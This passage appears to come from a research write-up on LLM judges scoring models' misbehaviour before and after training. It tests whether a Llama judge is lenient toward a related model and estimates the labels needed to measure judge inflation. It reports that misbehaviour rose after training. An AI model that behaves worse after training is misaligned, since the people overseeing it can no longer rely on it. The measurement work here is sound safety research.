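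Their main results allow a more direct comparison because both judges scored every model before and after training. One of those models, Llama 3.3 70B, is related to the Llama judge. On a scale adjusted for how much room each behaviour had to increase, its misbehaviour rose by 0.299 according to the Llama judge and 0.313 according to the GPT judge, so the Llama judge was more lenient by 0.014. It was also more lenient towards two unrelated models, by 0.028 for Ministral 3 14B and 0.001 for Qwen 3 8B, so it gave its relative no unusual advantage.

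This still compares one judge with another, and both could be wrong in the same direction. The 425 labels can't show whether they are, because they come from an earlier run and are not matched samples from before and after training. At 15% disagreement, measuring the panel's remaining inflation to within 5 points would take about 2,060 labels for each behaviour, nearly five times as many as the whole set.
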